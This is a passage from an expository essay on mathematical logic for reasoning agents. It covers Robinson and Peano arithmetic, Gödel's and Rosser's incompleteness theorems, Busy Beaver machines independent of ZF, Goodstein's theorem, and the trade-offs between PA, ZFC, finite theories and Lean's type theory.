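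- P7. ∀x (x = 0 ∨ ∃y (x = Sy))

In words, every number other than 0 is a successor. PA proves P7 by induction, so every theorem of Q is also a theorem of PA. Q is so weak that it does not prove ∀x (0 + x = x), yet it represents every computable function. For each computable function F there is a formula φ(x, y) such that, for all numbers n and m:

- if F(n) = m, Q proves φ(n, m)
- if F(n) ≠ m, Q proves ¬φ(n, m)

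For the squaring function, φ(x, y) can be y = x · x. Q proves 9 = 3 · 3 by calculating the product. Q can then refute 10 = 3 · 3 by refuting 10 = 9. By P2, we can remove one S at a time from both sides until we reach 1 = 0, which contradicts P1.

To see how this works for a program, take the earlier one that replaces 2 with 0, replaces 0 with 1, and halts at 1. The numbers 1521 and 6 code its history. The sentence "this program halts with output 1" states that some a and b code a sequence that starts with 2, follows the relation Step from each entry to the next, and reaches 1 at some position n. Q proves it as follows:

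| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β(1521, 6, 0) = 2 | 1521 = 7 · 217 + 2, and 2 < 7 |
| 2 | β(1521, 6, 1) = 0 | 1521 = 13 · 117 + 0, and 0 < 13 |
| 3 | β(1521, 6, 2) = 1 | 1521 = 19 · 80 + 1, and 1 < 19 |
| 4 | Step(2, 0) ∧ Step(0, 1) | the first two instructions |
| 5 | ∀i (i < 2 → (i = 0 ∨ i = 1)) | P1 to P4 and P7 |
| 6 | ∀i (i < 2 → Step(β(1521, 6, i), β(1521, 6, Si))) | from 1 to 5 |
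| 7 | the whole sentence | from 1, 3 and 6, with 1521 for a, 6 for b and 2 for n |

Only line 5 needs more than calculation. In Q, "i is less than 2" is best written as ∃z (Sz + i = 2), with the terms in that order because Q does not prove that x + y = y + x. By P7, i is either 0 or the successor of some j. If i = Sj, then P4 and P2 give Sz + j = 1. By P7 again, j is either 0, in which case i = 1, or a successor. If j were a successor, the same steps would make some successor equal to 0, which contradicts P1.

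A longer run needs a longer proof, but no new kind of step. A program could write the proof from the record of the run.

Refuting a false claim about a program's output, such as "this program halts with output 0", is harder. Q has to rule out every possible run with that output, and without induction it cannot prove in general that two runs of the same program agree. The usual remedy is to express "the program outputs y" with the formula "some number codes a complete run that ends with y, and no smaller number codes a complete run". If w is the code of the actual run, Q can prove, one number at a time, that no number up to w codes a run with the wrong output. Any number above w fails the second condition, because w is smaller and codes a complete run. PA does not need this formula, since it proves by induction that a program has at most one output.

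### The agent's action is a theorem

If the agent's program, with code g, halts with output 1, then PA proves Out(g, 1). The agent's theory defines A by the axiom Out(g, A), and PA proves that the program has at most one output, so the theory proves A = 1. The same reasoning applies to any other output, and to U if the program that computes the utility halts.

The agent does not need to have found this proof before it acts. The proof records the entire run, including the proof search, so it is complete only once the run is over.

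A comment under Nesov's post claims more broadly that ZFC can prove or disprove every statement of the form "this program, run on this data, produces this result". This is correct for programs that halt. If a program runs forever, the statement is false for every result, but ZFC may not be able to disprove it.

The two cases differ because running a program that halts proves that it halts. No finite part of a run proves that a program never halts, since the program might still halt later. A proof that it never halts needs a reason that covers every step. For example, suppose a program starts with 0, keeps adding 2, and halts if it reaches an odd number. PA proves by induction that the number is even after every step, so the program never halts. For more complicated programs, such a reason can be very hard to find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in the blog post *BusyBeaver(5)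 is now known to be 47,176,870* that there is no systematic method for finding one.

### The first incompleteness theorem

Gödel's *first incompleteness theorem* states that if a theory is consistent, includes Q, and has axioms that a program can recognise, then it neither proves nor refutes some sentence of its language. Another post by Aaronson, *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, begins by using the halting problem to give a short proof for sound theories.

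Suppose a theory T were both sound and complete. To find out whether a program p halts, we could go through all the proofs in T until we found one of "p halts" or one of "p never halts". We would eventually find one because T is complete, and what it proved would be true because T is sound. This procedure would decide whether any program halts, but Turing proved that no procedure can do that. So no sound theory of this kind is complete.

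A program that refers to itself gives a specific unprovable sentence, which the argument does not. Let M be a program that checks whether each finite string of symbols is a proof in T of the sentence "M never halts", and halts if it finds one.

Suppose T proves "M never halts". Then M, which searches for such a proof, eventually finds it and halts. Its run is a finite calculation, so T also proves "M halts", and T is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove "M never halts". In that case M finds no proof and runs forever, so the sentence is true. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* uses a machine of this sort to show that a true statement about halting can be unprovable. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) explains Gödel's original sentence in similar terms.

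For T to be incomplete, it must also fail to prove the false sentence "M halts". A sound theory does not prove it, but a theory that is merely consistent might. Gödel's proof assumed *ω-consistency*, meaning that T never proves "some number has property P" while also refuting P for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on. If T proved "M halts", it would prove that M halts after some number of steps. It would also refute by calculation, for each number n, the claim that M halts after n steps, so it would not be ω-consistent. An appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) notes that ω-consistency is weaker than soundness but stronger than consistency.

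In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough to make T incomplete. Let R be a program that searches for a proof in T of either "R returns 0" or "R does not return 0". R returns 1 if it first finds a proof that it returns 0, and returns 0 if it first finds a proof that it does not. Either way, R's finished run would give a proof in T of the opposite sentence, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves neither sentence, and R searches forever. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) proves Rosser's result and both of Gödel's theorems from basic facts about programs.

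### The second incompleteness theorem

The sentence Con(PA) states that PA proves no contradiction. It can be written as ¬Prov(⌜0 = S0⌝), which means that there is no proof in PA that 0 = 1. Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem* states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The same holds for ZFC and other theories with enough arithmetic.

The proof turns part of the previous argument into a proof inside the theory. Let M now search for proofs in PA:

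1. If M halts, PA proves "M never halts", because finding such a proof is the only thing that makes M halt.
2. If M halts, PA also proves "M halts", because M's run is a finished calculation.
3. So if M halts, PA is inconsistent. In other words, if PA is consistent, M never halts.

These steps are about programs and proofs, which can be coded as numbers in PA. The second step takes the most work to formalise, because PA has to prove a general statement about halting runs by induction instead of calculating one run. PA therefore proves Con(PA) → "M never halts". If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove "M never halts" by modus ponens. But if PA is consistent, it does not prove that sentence, so it does not prove Con(PA) either. The web page *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* gives a similar sketch.

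A consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency. If we add ¬Con(PA) to PA as an axiom, the result is consistent as long as PA is, since a contradiction would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The new theory proves that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually succeeds. (In its models, the search succeeds after a nonstandard number of steps.) An agent that reasons with this theory would calculate every sum correctly and never derive a contradiction. It would also accept any bet that pays when the search succeeds, but the bet would never pay because the search never actually succeeds.

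### A machine that ZFC cannot settle

The program M is easy to describe, but it gives little indication of how complicated a program must be before ZFC cannot settle whether it halts. Researchers measure this with Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. For each state and each symbol it may read, a table specifies what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. If the machine uses only two symbols and starts on a blank tape, the number of states is a simple measure of its size.

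Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC cannot prove to run forever, if ZFC is consistent. The machine searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman and halts if it finds one. The truth of the statement implies that ZFC is consistent, so a proof in ZFC that the machine runs forever would yield a proof of Con(ZFC), which the second theorem rules out. They used Friedman's statement because they expected the more obvious design, a machine that lists the theorems of ZFC and halts at a contradiction, to need far more states.

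Whether the machine actually runs forever depends on the consistency of a set theory stronger than ZFC. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman has not published a proof of the result the machine relies on. The later record machines use the obvious design, which is smaller and does not rely on that result. They search directly for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Omitting that axiom makes no difference here, because ZF and ZFC prove exactly the same statements about whether machines halt.

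| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

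The table omits some intermediate records. The 215-state machine was the smallest on BusyBeaverWiki's list in early November 2026. The last three machines come with formal proofs that their contributors wrote, with help from AI models, for the proof checker Rocq. A machine built specifically for PA in February 2026 has 372 states. The 215-state machine now gives a better bound for PA, because if PA proved that it runs forever, ZF would too.

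These machines also limit which values of the Busy Beaver function a theory can prove. In the version that counts steps, BB(n) is the most steps that any halting n-state machine takes. Suppose ZF proved that BB(215) is some number k. ZF proves the result of any finished calculation, so it would prove that the 215-state machine is still running after k steps. Any 215-state machine that runs for more than BB(215) steps never halts, so ZF would have proved that this one never halts, which is impossible if ZF is consistent.

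### The fifth Busy Beaver number

By contrast, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) is 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after exactly that many steps. The difficult part was proving that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts.

There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. The proof leaves out those that duplicate others in all relevant respects, which reduces the number to 181,385,789. It settles nearly all of these with programs called deciders, each of which recognises some family of machines. Most deciders look for a set of tape configurations that the machine starts in and cannot leave, and that contains no halting configuration. The even numbers play the same part for the program that keeps adding 2. Thirteen machines needed individual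 proofs. One of them, "Skelet #1", enters an infinite loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another, "Skelet #17", takes up almost 7,000 lines.

Coq, as Rocq was then called, checked the whole proof. The July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that contributors also translated the proof into Lean, mostly with the AI model Claude. Coq's own theory is stronger than ZF, so a statement proved in Coq may not be provable in ZF. BusyBeaverWiki notes, however, that this proof uses only techniques that ZF can formalise. ZF can therefore prove the values up to BB(5). If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215). Aaronson conjectured that ZF already fails at BB(20) and PA at BB(10).

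Nobody has determined BB(6). The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Here 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below. By the argument for Q, a step-by-step record would prove that this machine halts, but nobody could write that record down. The proof people use relies on general rules that cover huge numbers of steps at once. Without induction, an agent could be certain that a proof exists but have no practical way to produce it.

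Another six-state machine, Antihydra, shows why the remaining cases are hard. It in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This seems very unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens. The August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that fewer than 1,000 six-state machines are still undecided.

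Failing to find a proof of this kind is not evidence that the theory has none. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In 2025 nobody knew whether it halts. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis in Lean. If the proof is right, the machine never halts. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians reported a day later that several proof-checkers had verified every step of the proof.

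### What incompleteness means for an agent

Suppose an agent that reasons in ZFC can either take 5 for certain or bet on the 215-state machine. The bet pays 10 if the machine never halts and nothing if it halts. Anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent should take the bet, but the agent cannot prove in ZFC that the machine never halts, no matter how much computing power it has.

The designer could add Con(ZFC) as an axiom, and the agent could then prove that the machine never halts. But the extended theory could not prove its own consistency, and there would be another machine whose halting it could not settle. Incompleteness is always relative to a theory. ZFC proves Con(PA), for example, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can be certain that PA is consistent, while one that reasons in PA cannot.

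Few decisions depend on truths that the theory cannot prove, and an agent can often choose an action that avoids them. For example, an agent that has to output a program that never halts can choose a simple endless loop, even if there are other endless programs that its theory cannot prove endless. A limited proof search will also miss many provable sentences, and this may affect the agent far more often.

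No program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. If PA is sound, a program halts exactly when PA proves that it halts, so a program that could decide which sentences PA proves would solve the halting problem. An agent that has searched for a proof for a long time without success therefore cannot in general tell whether more searching would find one.

The theorems also place no special restriction on agents that reason by proof. Any program that prints sentences of arithmetic, by whatever method, must leave out some true ones if it never prints a false one, because otherwise we could use it to solve the halting problem. This holds for a language model as much as for a theorem prover, but it doesn't follow that either will miss anything its users care about. The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* also suggests that the theorems may limit language models, on the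 grounds that probability and statistics are themselves formal systems. This is a poor reason, since we can also use statistics to describe the weather, and that doesn't make the weather a formal system.

### Whether minds escape the theorems

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that the theorems show human minds to be different from machines. The physicist Roger Penrose defended similar arguments in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Applied to the program M, the argument is as follows. Suppose some theory T proves exactly the arithmetic statements that I can prove. T cannot prove that its program M never halts. But I have just followed the argument that M never halts, so I can prove something that T cannot. T therefore does not fully describe my abilities, and the same reasoning applies to any other theory.

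The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that I have proved only that *if* T is consistent, M never halts. PA proves the same conditional about itself, and so does any other theory with enough arithmetic. To conclude that M never halts, I would also have to know that T is consistent. I may well know this about PA, whose axioms are short and seem obviously true of the natural numbers. But I do not know that my own mathematical reasoning is consistent, and a theory that described all of it would be enormously complicated. I might not even recognise it as a description of myself.

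Lucas answered that we must at least regard ourselves as consistent, since we reject contradictions when we notice them. But people can be confident in an inconsistent theory for years. Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. A program could also discard axioms when it finds a contradiction, but this would not prove the remaining axioms consistent.

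In his second book, Penrose tries to avoid the objection. Suppose I am certain that my reasoning is sound, and suppose also that I am T. Then T is sound, and so is the larger theory formed by adding the assumption "I am T". I can therefore conclude that the larger theory's unprovable sentence is true. But I reached that conclusion by assuming that I am T, so the larger theory should prove the sentence too, which is a contradiction. Penrose concludes that I am not T. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the first assumption is at fault, because a system that is certain of its own soundness in this unrestricted way runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a machine. Löb's theorem places a closely related limit on what a theory can prove about its own reliability.

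## Why Peano arithmetic or ZFC can serve, and the case for other theories

Every consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, so incompleteness alone gives a designer little reason to prefer one such theory to another. The choice depends more on what the agent has to do with its theory. Four requirements matter most:

- A program can check any proof in the theory.
- The theory can describe programs, including the agent's own, and prove the results of their finished runs.
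- The theory can prove general claims, for example that a program gives the right output for every input.
- There are good reasons to believe that its theorems are true.

| | Q | PA | ZFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable proofs | yes | yes | yes |
| Programs and their runs | yes | yes | yes, with sets as numbers |
| General claims | very few | most ordinary claims about numbers and programs | these, and claims about real numbers, functions and sets |
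| What one has to believe | seven simple facts about numbers | these, and induction for every formula | a vast universe of infinite sets |

The requirement about programs excludes some otherwise attractive theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, a theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as consistent, complete and decidable, which means that a program can determine whether each sentence in its language is true. But its decidability also makes it useless for describing programs. If we could mechanically translate "program p halts" into its language, the decision procedure would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

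### A loop that needs induction

A program can add two numbers x and y by starting at x and counting up by one, y times. It takes a million steps to add 3 and 1,000,000 in that order, but only three if we swap them. An agent could make the program faster by swapping the inputs whenever the second is larger. Before doing so, it should prove that swapping never changes the output.

P3 and P4 describe this program exactly. Counting up zero times from x gives x, and counting up Sy times gives one more than counting up y times. So the agent needs to prove ∀x ∀y (x + y = y + x).

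Q proves that x + y = y + x for any two particular natural numbers, but it doesn't prove the general statement. To see why, consider a model that extends the natural numbers with two objects, a and b, each of which is its own successor. In this model, a + n = a and b + n = b for every natural number n, while x + a = b and x + b = a for every x in the model. With a suitable definition of multiplication, all the axioms of Q are true in the model, but a + 0 = a and 0 + a = b.

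PA proves the general claim with three inductions on y:

1. 0 + y = y. (The proof is the same as the earlier one for 0 + x = x.)
2. Sx + y = S(x + y). For y = 0, both sides are Sx. If the equation holds for y, then Sx + Sy = S(Sx + y) = SS(x + y) = S(x + Sy).
3. x + y = y + x. For y = 0, this follows from P3 and line 1. If the equation holds for y, then x + Sy = S(x + y) = S(y + x) = Sy + x, by line 2.

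### The case for PA and the case for ZFC

The main argument for PA is that it assumes little. Formulas, proofs and programs are finite strings, and anyone who talks about finite strings of any length already relies on the idea of a natural number. PA adds only the basic facts about those numbers and induction. This is enough for the usual questions in agent foundations, such as what a program outputs or whether a sentence has a proof.

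ZFC is more convenient for an agent that has to reason about the physical world. Suppose an object of mass m moves along a line, x(t) is its position at time t, and the force on it is −V′(x), where V is its potential energy. Newton's second law states that m · x″ = −V′(x). The total energy is E = ½m(x′)² + V(x), and its rate of change is

E′ = m · x′ · x″ + V′(x) · x′ = x′ · (m · x″ + V′(x)) = 0.

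A function whose rate of change is always zero is constant, so energy is conserved. This argument translates directly into ZFC, where x and V are functions on the real numbers and the theorem covers every motion that obeys the law. The agent can then work out, without simulating the fall, that a weight dropped from 5 metres lands at about 9.9 metres per second.

Second-order arithmetic, whose variables range over natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, is an intermediate option between approximating these functions in PA and using all of ZFC. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) notes that it can describe most of the sets of real numbers that occur in everyday mathematics, though it cannot make claims about all functions from real numbers to real numbers. It can handle continuous functions, since a set of natural numbers can code each of them. The energy argument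 needs nothing more, so ZFC is convenient here but not necessary.

### Goodstein's theorem

ZFC also proves statements about natural numbers that PA does not. One is Con(PA), which follows from ZFC's proof that all theorems of PA are true.

Con(PA) is a statement about proofs, while Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, is about ordinary arithmetic. To form a Goodstein sequence, we write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. We then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. If we start with 3, which is 2 + 1, the next number is (3 + 1) − 1 = 3. In base 3 this is written "3", so the next number is 4 − 1 = 3. From then on the number is smaller than the base, so each step only subtracts 1. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2,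 1, 0.

If we start with 4, the numbers grow at first:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3² · 2 + 3 · 2 + 2 | ω² · 2 + ω · 2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4² · 2 + 4 · 2 + 1 | ω² · 2 + ω · 2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5² · 2 + 5 · 2 | ω² · 2 + ω · 2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6² · 2 + 6 + 5 | ω² · 2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 7² · 2 + 7 + 4 | ω² · 2 + ω + 4 |

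This sequence reaches 0 after 3 · 2ⁿ − 3 steps, where n is 402,653,211. The number of steps has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem states that such a sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

The reason is in the last column. Its entries are *ordinals*, which extend the natural numbers beyond the finite. The ordinal ω comes after all the natural numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2, ω² and ω^ω. Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, because ω replaces the base both before and after the change. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. So the ordinals decrease at every step even while the numbers grow, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. From ω, for example, the first step down leads to some finite number, from which only finitely many steps remain. ZFC proves that every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends, whatever ordinal it starts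 from.

PA can code the ordinals in the table as numbers, but it cannot prove all the facts about them that this argument needs. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, traces this to Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 work. Let ε₀ be the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into one with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in PA would then give an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals. If PA could prove that no such sequence exists below ε₀, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

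Goodstein allowed the base to increase by any amount at each step, and showed that the general statement is equivalent to the absence of infinite descent below ε₀. According to Rathjen, the first version of Goodstein's paper also claimed that number theory cannot prove the statement. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that the statement is about arbitrary sequences, so the language of PA cannot express it, and Goodstein removed the claim. Goodstein could have kept the claim by restricting the theorem to sequences that a simple kind of program can compute. In 1982, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove the version in which the base increases by one. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) notes that most articles now present this version as Goodstein's own.

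An agent that reasons in PA could prove, for any particular starting number, that a program computing the sequence eventually halts. It could not prove that the program halts for all starting numbers, because the number of steps grows too fast for PA to prove that it is always finite. Programs that people run don't take anything like this long, so an agent would rarely need ZFC for this reason.

### Shorter proofs in stronger theories

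A stronger theory can also have much shorter proofs of theorems that the weaker one already proves. Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936, now known as his speed-up theorem. Consider the following sentence, which refers to itself using the diagonalization from Tarski's theorem:

L: No proof of L in PA has fewer than a googolplex symbols.

L is the sentence "L has no proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) with fewer than a googolplex symbols," where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If L had a proof that short, PA could verify the proof by calculation and so prove that L is false. PA would then prove both L and its negation. So if PA is consistent, L is true. PA can also prove L, by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and showing that none is a proof of L. But because L is true, every proof of L in PA, including this one, has at least a googolplex symbols.

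In ZFC, L has a proof of ordinary length, consisting of a proof of Con(PA) and the argument above. Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom also allows a proof of ordinary length, so a designer can sometimes shorten a proof by adding a single axiom.

L is an artificial example, but the effect is more general. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) cites Rohit Parikh's 1973 proof that second-order arithmetic has shorter proofs than first-order arithmetic, and remarks that short proofs seem easier to find. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* gives an example with two theories weaker than PA. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) does not allow induction on statements of the form "there is a number such that …". Adding induction for the simplest of these statements shortens some proofs by more than any exponential function of their length.

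This matters to an agent that searches only for proofs up to some length, since it misses any theorem whose shortest proof is longer. But a stronger theory has more axioms to try at each step, so a shorter proof does not always mean a shorter search.

### The risk of a contradiction

If a theory is inconsistent, every stronger theory is too, and a stronger theory may be inconsistent even if the weaker one is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. It proves both φ and ¬φ for some sentence φ. From φ it can derive "φ or ψ" for any sentence ψ, and from that and ¬φ it can derive ψ.

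PA seems very unlikely to be inconsistent, because its axioms are evidently true of the natural numbers. ZFC assumes much more, in particular that infinite sets have power sets. The best evidence for its consistency is that mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) also derives ZFC's consistency from the existence of a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. This is an infinite size that one cannot reach from smaller sizes by taking power sets or unions, and the sets one can build below it form a model of ZFC. But ZFC cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, and someone who doubts ZFC has even more reason to doubt this further axiom.

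If a consistent theory that includes Q proves that a program never halts, then the program never halts, because if it did, the theory could also prove that it halts. The same applies to "this program never gives the wrong output", if running the program is enough to detect a wrong output. An agent that uses ZFC for claims like these needs ZFC only to be consistent, even if everything ZFC proves about infinite sets is false. Consistency is not enough for claims that a program eventually halts, because a consistent theory can prove false claims of this kind.

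### Hibbard's finite theories

In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Bill Hibbard argues that neither PA nor ZFC is necessary, because the universe can hold only a finite amount of information. He puts the limit at 10¹²⁰ bits, based on calculations by the physicist Seth Lloyd. He recommends that an agent use a theory whose variables range over a finite domain. Such a theory is complete and decidable, and it is consistent because it has a model by construction.

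Hibbard explains the decision procedure in his book with an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and in which 1 + 2 = 0. The procedure replaces "for all" with a list of cases joined by "and", and "there is" with a list joined by "or". The sentence ∀x ∃y (x + y = 0) becomes

(0 + 0 = 0 ∨ 0 + 1 = 0 ∨ 0 + 2 = 0) ∧ (1 + 0 = 0 ∨ 1 + 1 = 0 ∨ 1 + 2 = 0) ∧ (2 + 0 = 0 ∨ 2 + 1 = 0 ∨ 2 + 2 = 0).

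A program can look up each sum in a table. Every bracket contains a true equation, so the sentence is true.

The book also estimates how many objects a theory of the actual universe would have to cover over the next trillion years:

| Objects | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Bits of information | 10¹²⁴ |
| States of the universe, n | 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ |
| Time steps, t | 5 × 10⁶¹ |
| Possible environments for an agent | n to the power n³ |
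| Possible histories of an agent, h | n to the power 2t |
| Possible policies | n to the power h |

The figure for time steps looks several times too low. A trillion years divided by 10⁻⁴³ seconds, the shortest interval Hibbard counts, is about 3 × 10⁶². The argument requires only that all these numbers be finite.

The domains are so large, however, that the decision procedure is useless in practice. To confirm that x + y = y + x in 64-bit computer arithmetic, it would have to check 2¹²⁸ pairs of numbers, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take around ten trillion years at a billion billion pairs per second. To confirm a claim about all states of the universe, it would have to check a list of 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ entries, far more than fit in a universe that holds 10¹²⁴ bits. Hibbard accepts that the procedure may be unworkable for very large domains. He suggests defining functions by equations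 instead of tables and searching for ordinary proofs, and concedes that the agent may then fail to prove some truths. In that case, decidability and completeness no longer help the agent, and only consistency does.

Induction can provide the short proofs. It also holds in Hibbard's three-number arithmetic, because starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1 reaches every number. The proof that the counting program's inputs can be swapped used only P3, P4 and induction, all of which are true there. The same proof works for 64-bit numbers that wrap around to 0 after the largest. A designer who wants a finite domain can therefore keep induction and drop only the axioms that make the numbers go on forever.

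The remaining disagreement is about whether to fix a largest size in advance. A theorem of PA about programs covers memories of every size. A designer who proves a theorem only for a finite domain may have to prove it again if that domain turns out to be too small. Hibbard's limit rose from 10¹²⁰ bits in the paper to 10¹²⁴ in the book, where he looks a trillion years ahead.

Hibbard also hopes to avoid the limits on what an agent can prove about its own theory and about the theories of agents it builds. He argues that a finite theory cannot express its own consistency, because this would be a claim about infinitely many proofs, and he reports that he could find nothing like Gödel's theorems for finite domains. But logicians have studied a finite version of the consistency statement, which asserts that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If the statement is true, even a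 weak theory can prove it by checking all such proofs, so the question is how long the proof must be. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, report Pavel Pudlák's result that many natural theories prove this statement about themselves with proofs whose length is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Pudlák conjectures that they have no such short proofs of the statement for considerably stronger theories. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) shows that short proofs can still exist when the other theory is only slightly stronger. If the conjecture is right, an agent with limited memory would need very long proofs in cases where Gödel's second theorem rules out any proof for an ideal agent.

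### Arithmetic with a largest number

When a result is too large, a real computer may stop with an error instead of starting again at 0, so some sums do not exist. Pantelis (2024), in *RA*, takes this into account in designing a software agent that looks for the laws behind observed phenomena. The agent reasons about programs as a machine with finite resources would run them, and it accepts a computer model only if the model is provably computable and agrees with observation.

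On a machine with a largest and a smallest integer, familiar laws of arithmetic need extra conditions. Suppose the range is −10 to 10. Then 7 + (5 + (−5)) is 7, but (7 + 5) + (−5) has no value because 7 + 5 is too large. An agent that freely rearranged sums could turn a program that works into one that stops with an error. Before rearranging a sum, the agent has to prove that each intermediate result exists and that the final results agree.

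The agent should therefore describe the machine accurately, but it can do so in PA. PA can define an operation that gives x + y when the sum is within the machine's limit and an error otherwise. The agent can then prove in PA which rearrangements are safe. If it leaves the limit as a variable, the proof also applies to a machine with larger numbers.

### The type theories of proof assistants

Most of the large computer-checked proofs of recent years use neither PA nor ZFC. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are based on *type theory*, in which every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, and a function that doubles a number has the type Nat → Nat. A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so the checker verifies a proof by checking that the expression has the right type. The definition of Nat comes with a principle of induction, and the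 checker can run a function such as doubling directly, without Gödel's beta function. This suits an agent that reasons about programs, although the agent still has to describe step by step any program that may run forever.

Lean's type theory assumes more than ZFC, even though it was designed for checking programs. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, cites his earlier proof that Lean's type theory is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for each number n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. The converse also holds. The extra strength comes from *universes*, which are types whose members are types. In an online exchange about Fermat's Last Theorem (Buzzard and Rute, 2025), Kevin Buzzard explains that it is apparently hard to show that a given Lean proof doesn't need inaccessible cardinals, because universes appear everywhere in the theory. An agent that used Lean's theory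 would therefore rely on strong assumptions even for theorems that PA could prove.

The additional strength doesn't settle every question. For example, neither ZFC nor Lean can prove or refute the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Carneiro mentions the hypothesis in another online exchange, Carneiro and Paz (2024).

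Even if two theories are each consistent whenever the other is, they can prove different things. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC and ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. To rule out such a discrepancy between Lean and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, they prove that the two have the same theorems in the language of second-order arithmetic. In one direction, they use Benjamin Werner's construction, which represents sets as trees inside the type theory, and check in Lean that statements about numbers keep their meaning there. In the other direction, they use Carneiro's model of Lean's types as sets. Any given proof needs only finitely many universes, and so only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. Since both theories prove the same claims about programs, a designer can choose between them for convenience when reasoning about such claims.

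Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, shows that Lean's theory can prove Con(ZF) without the axiom of choice. The formal proof, about 2,000 lines long, needs only two universes and the law of excluded middle ("φ or not φ"). Removing choice therefore would not give a cautious designer a theory weaker than ZF. One would expect a much weaker theory, because set theory's replacement axioms need a function that gives an object for each member of a set, and in Lean, a proof that exactly one suitable object exists does not provide such a function without choice.

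Other type theories are much weaker. The logician Per Martin-Löf's type theory, which treats a proof that an object exists as a way of constructing it, is far weaker than ZF. *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* (2016) shows that adding the univalence axiom, which treats equivalent types as equal, does not change the theory's strength. Some writers had claimed that this axiom requires infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

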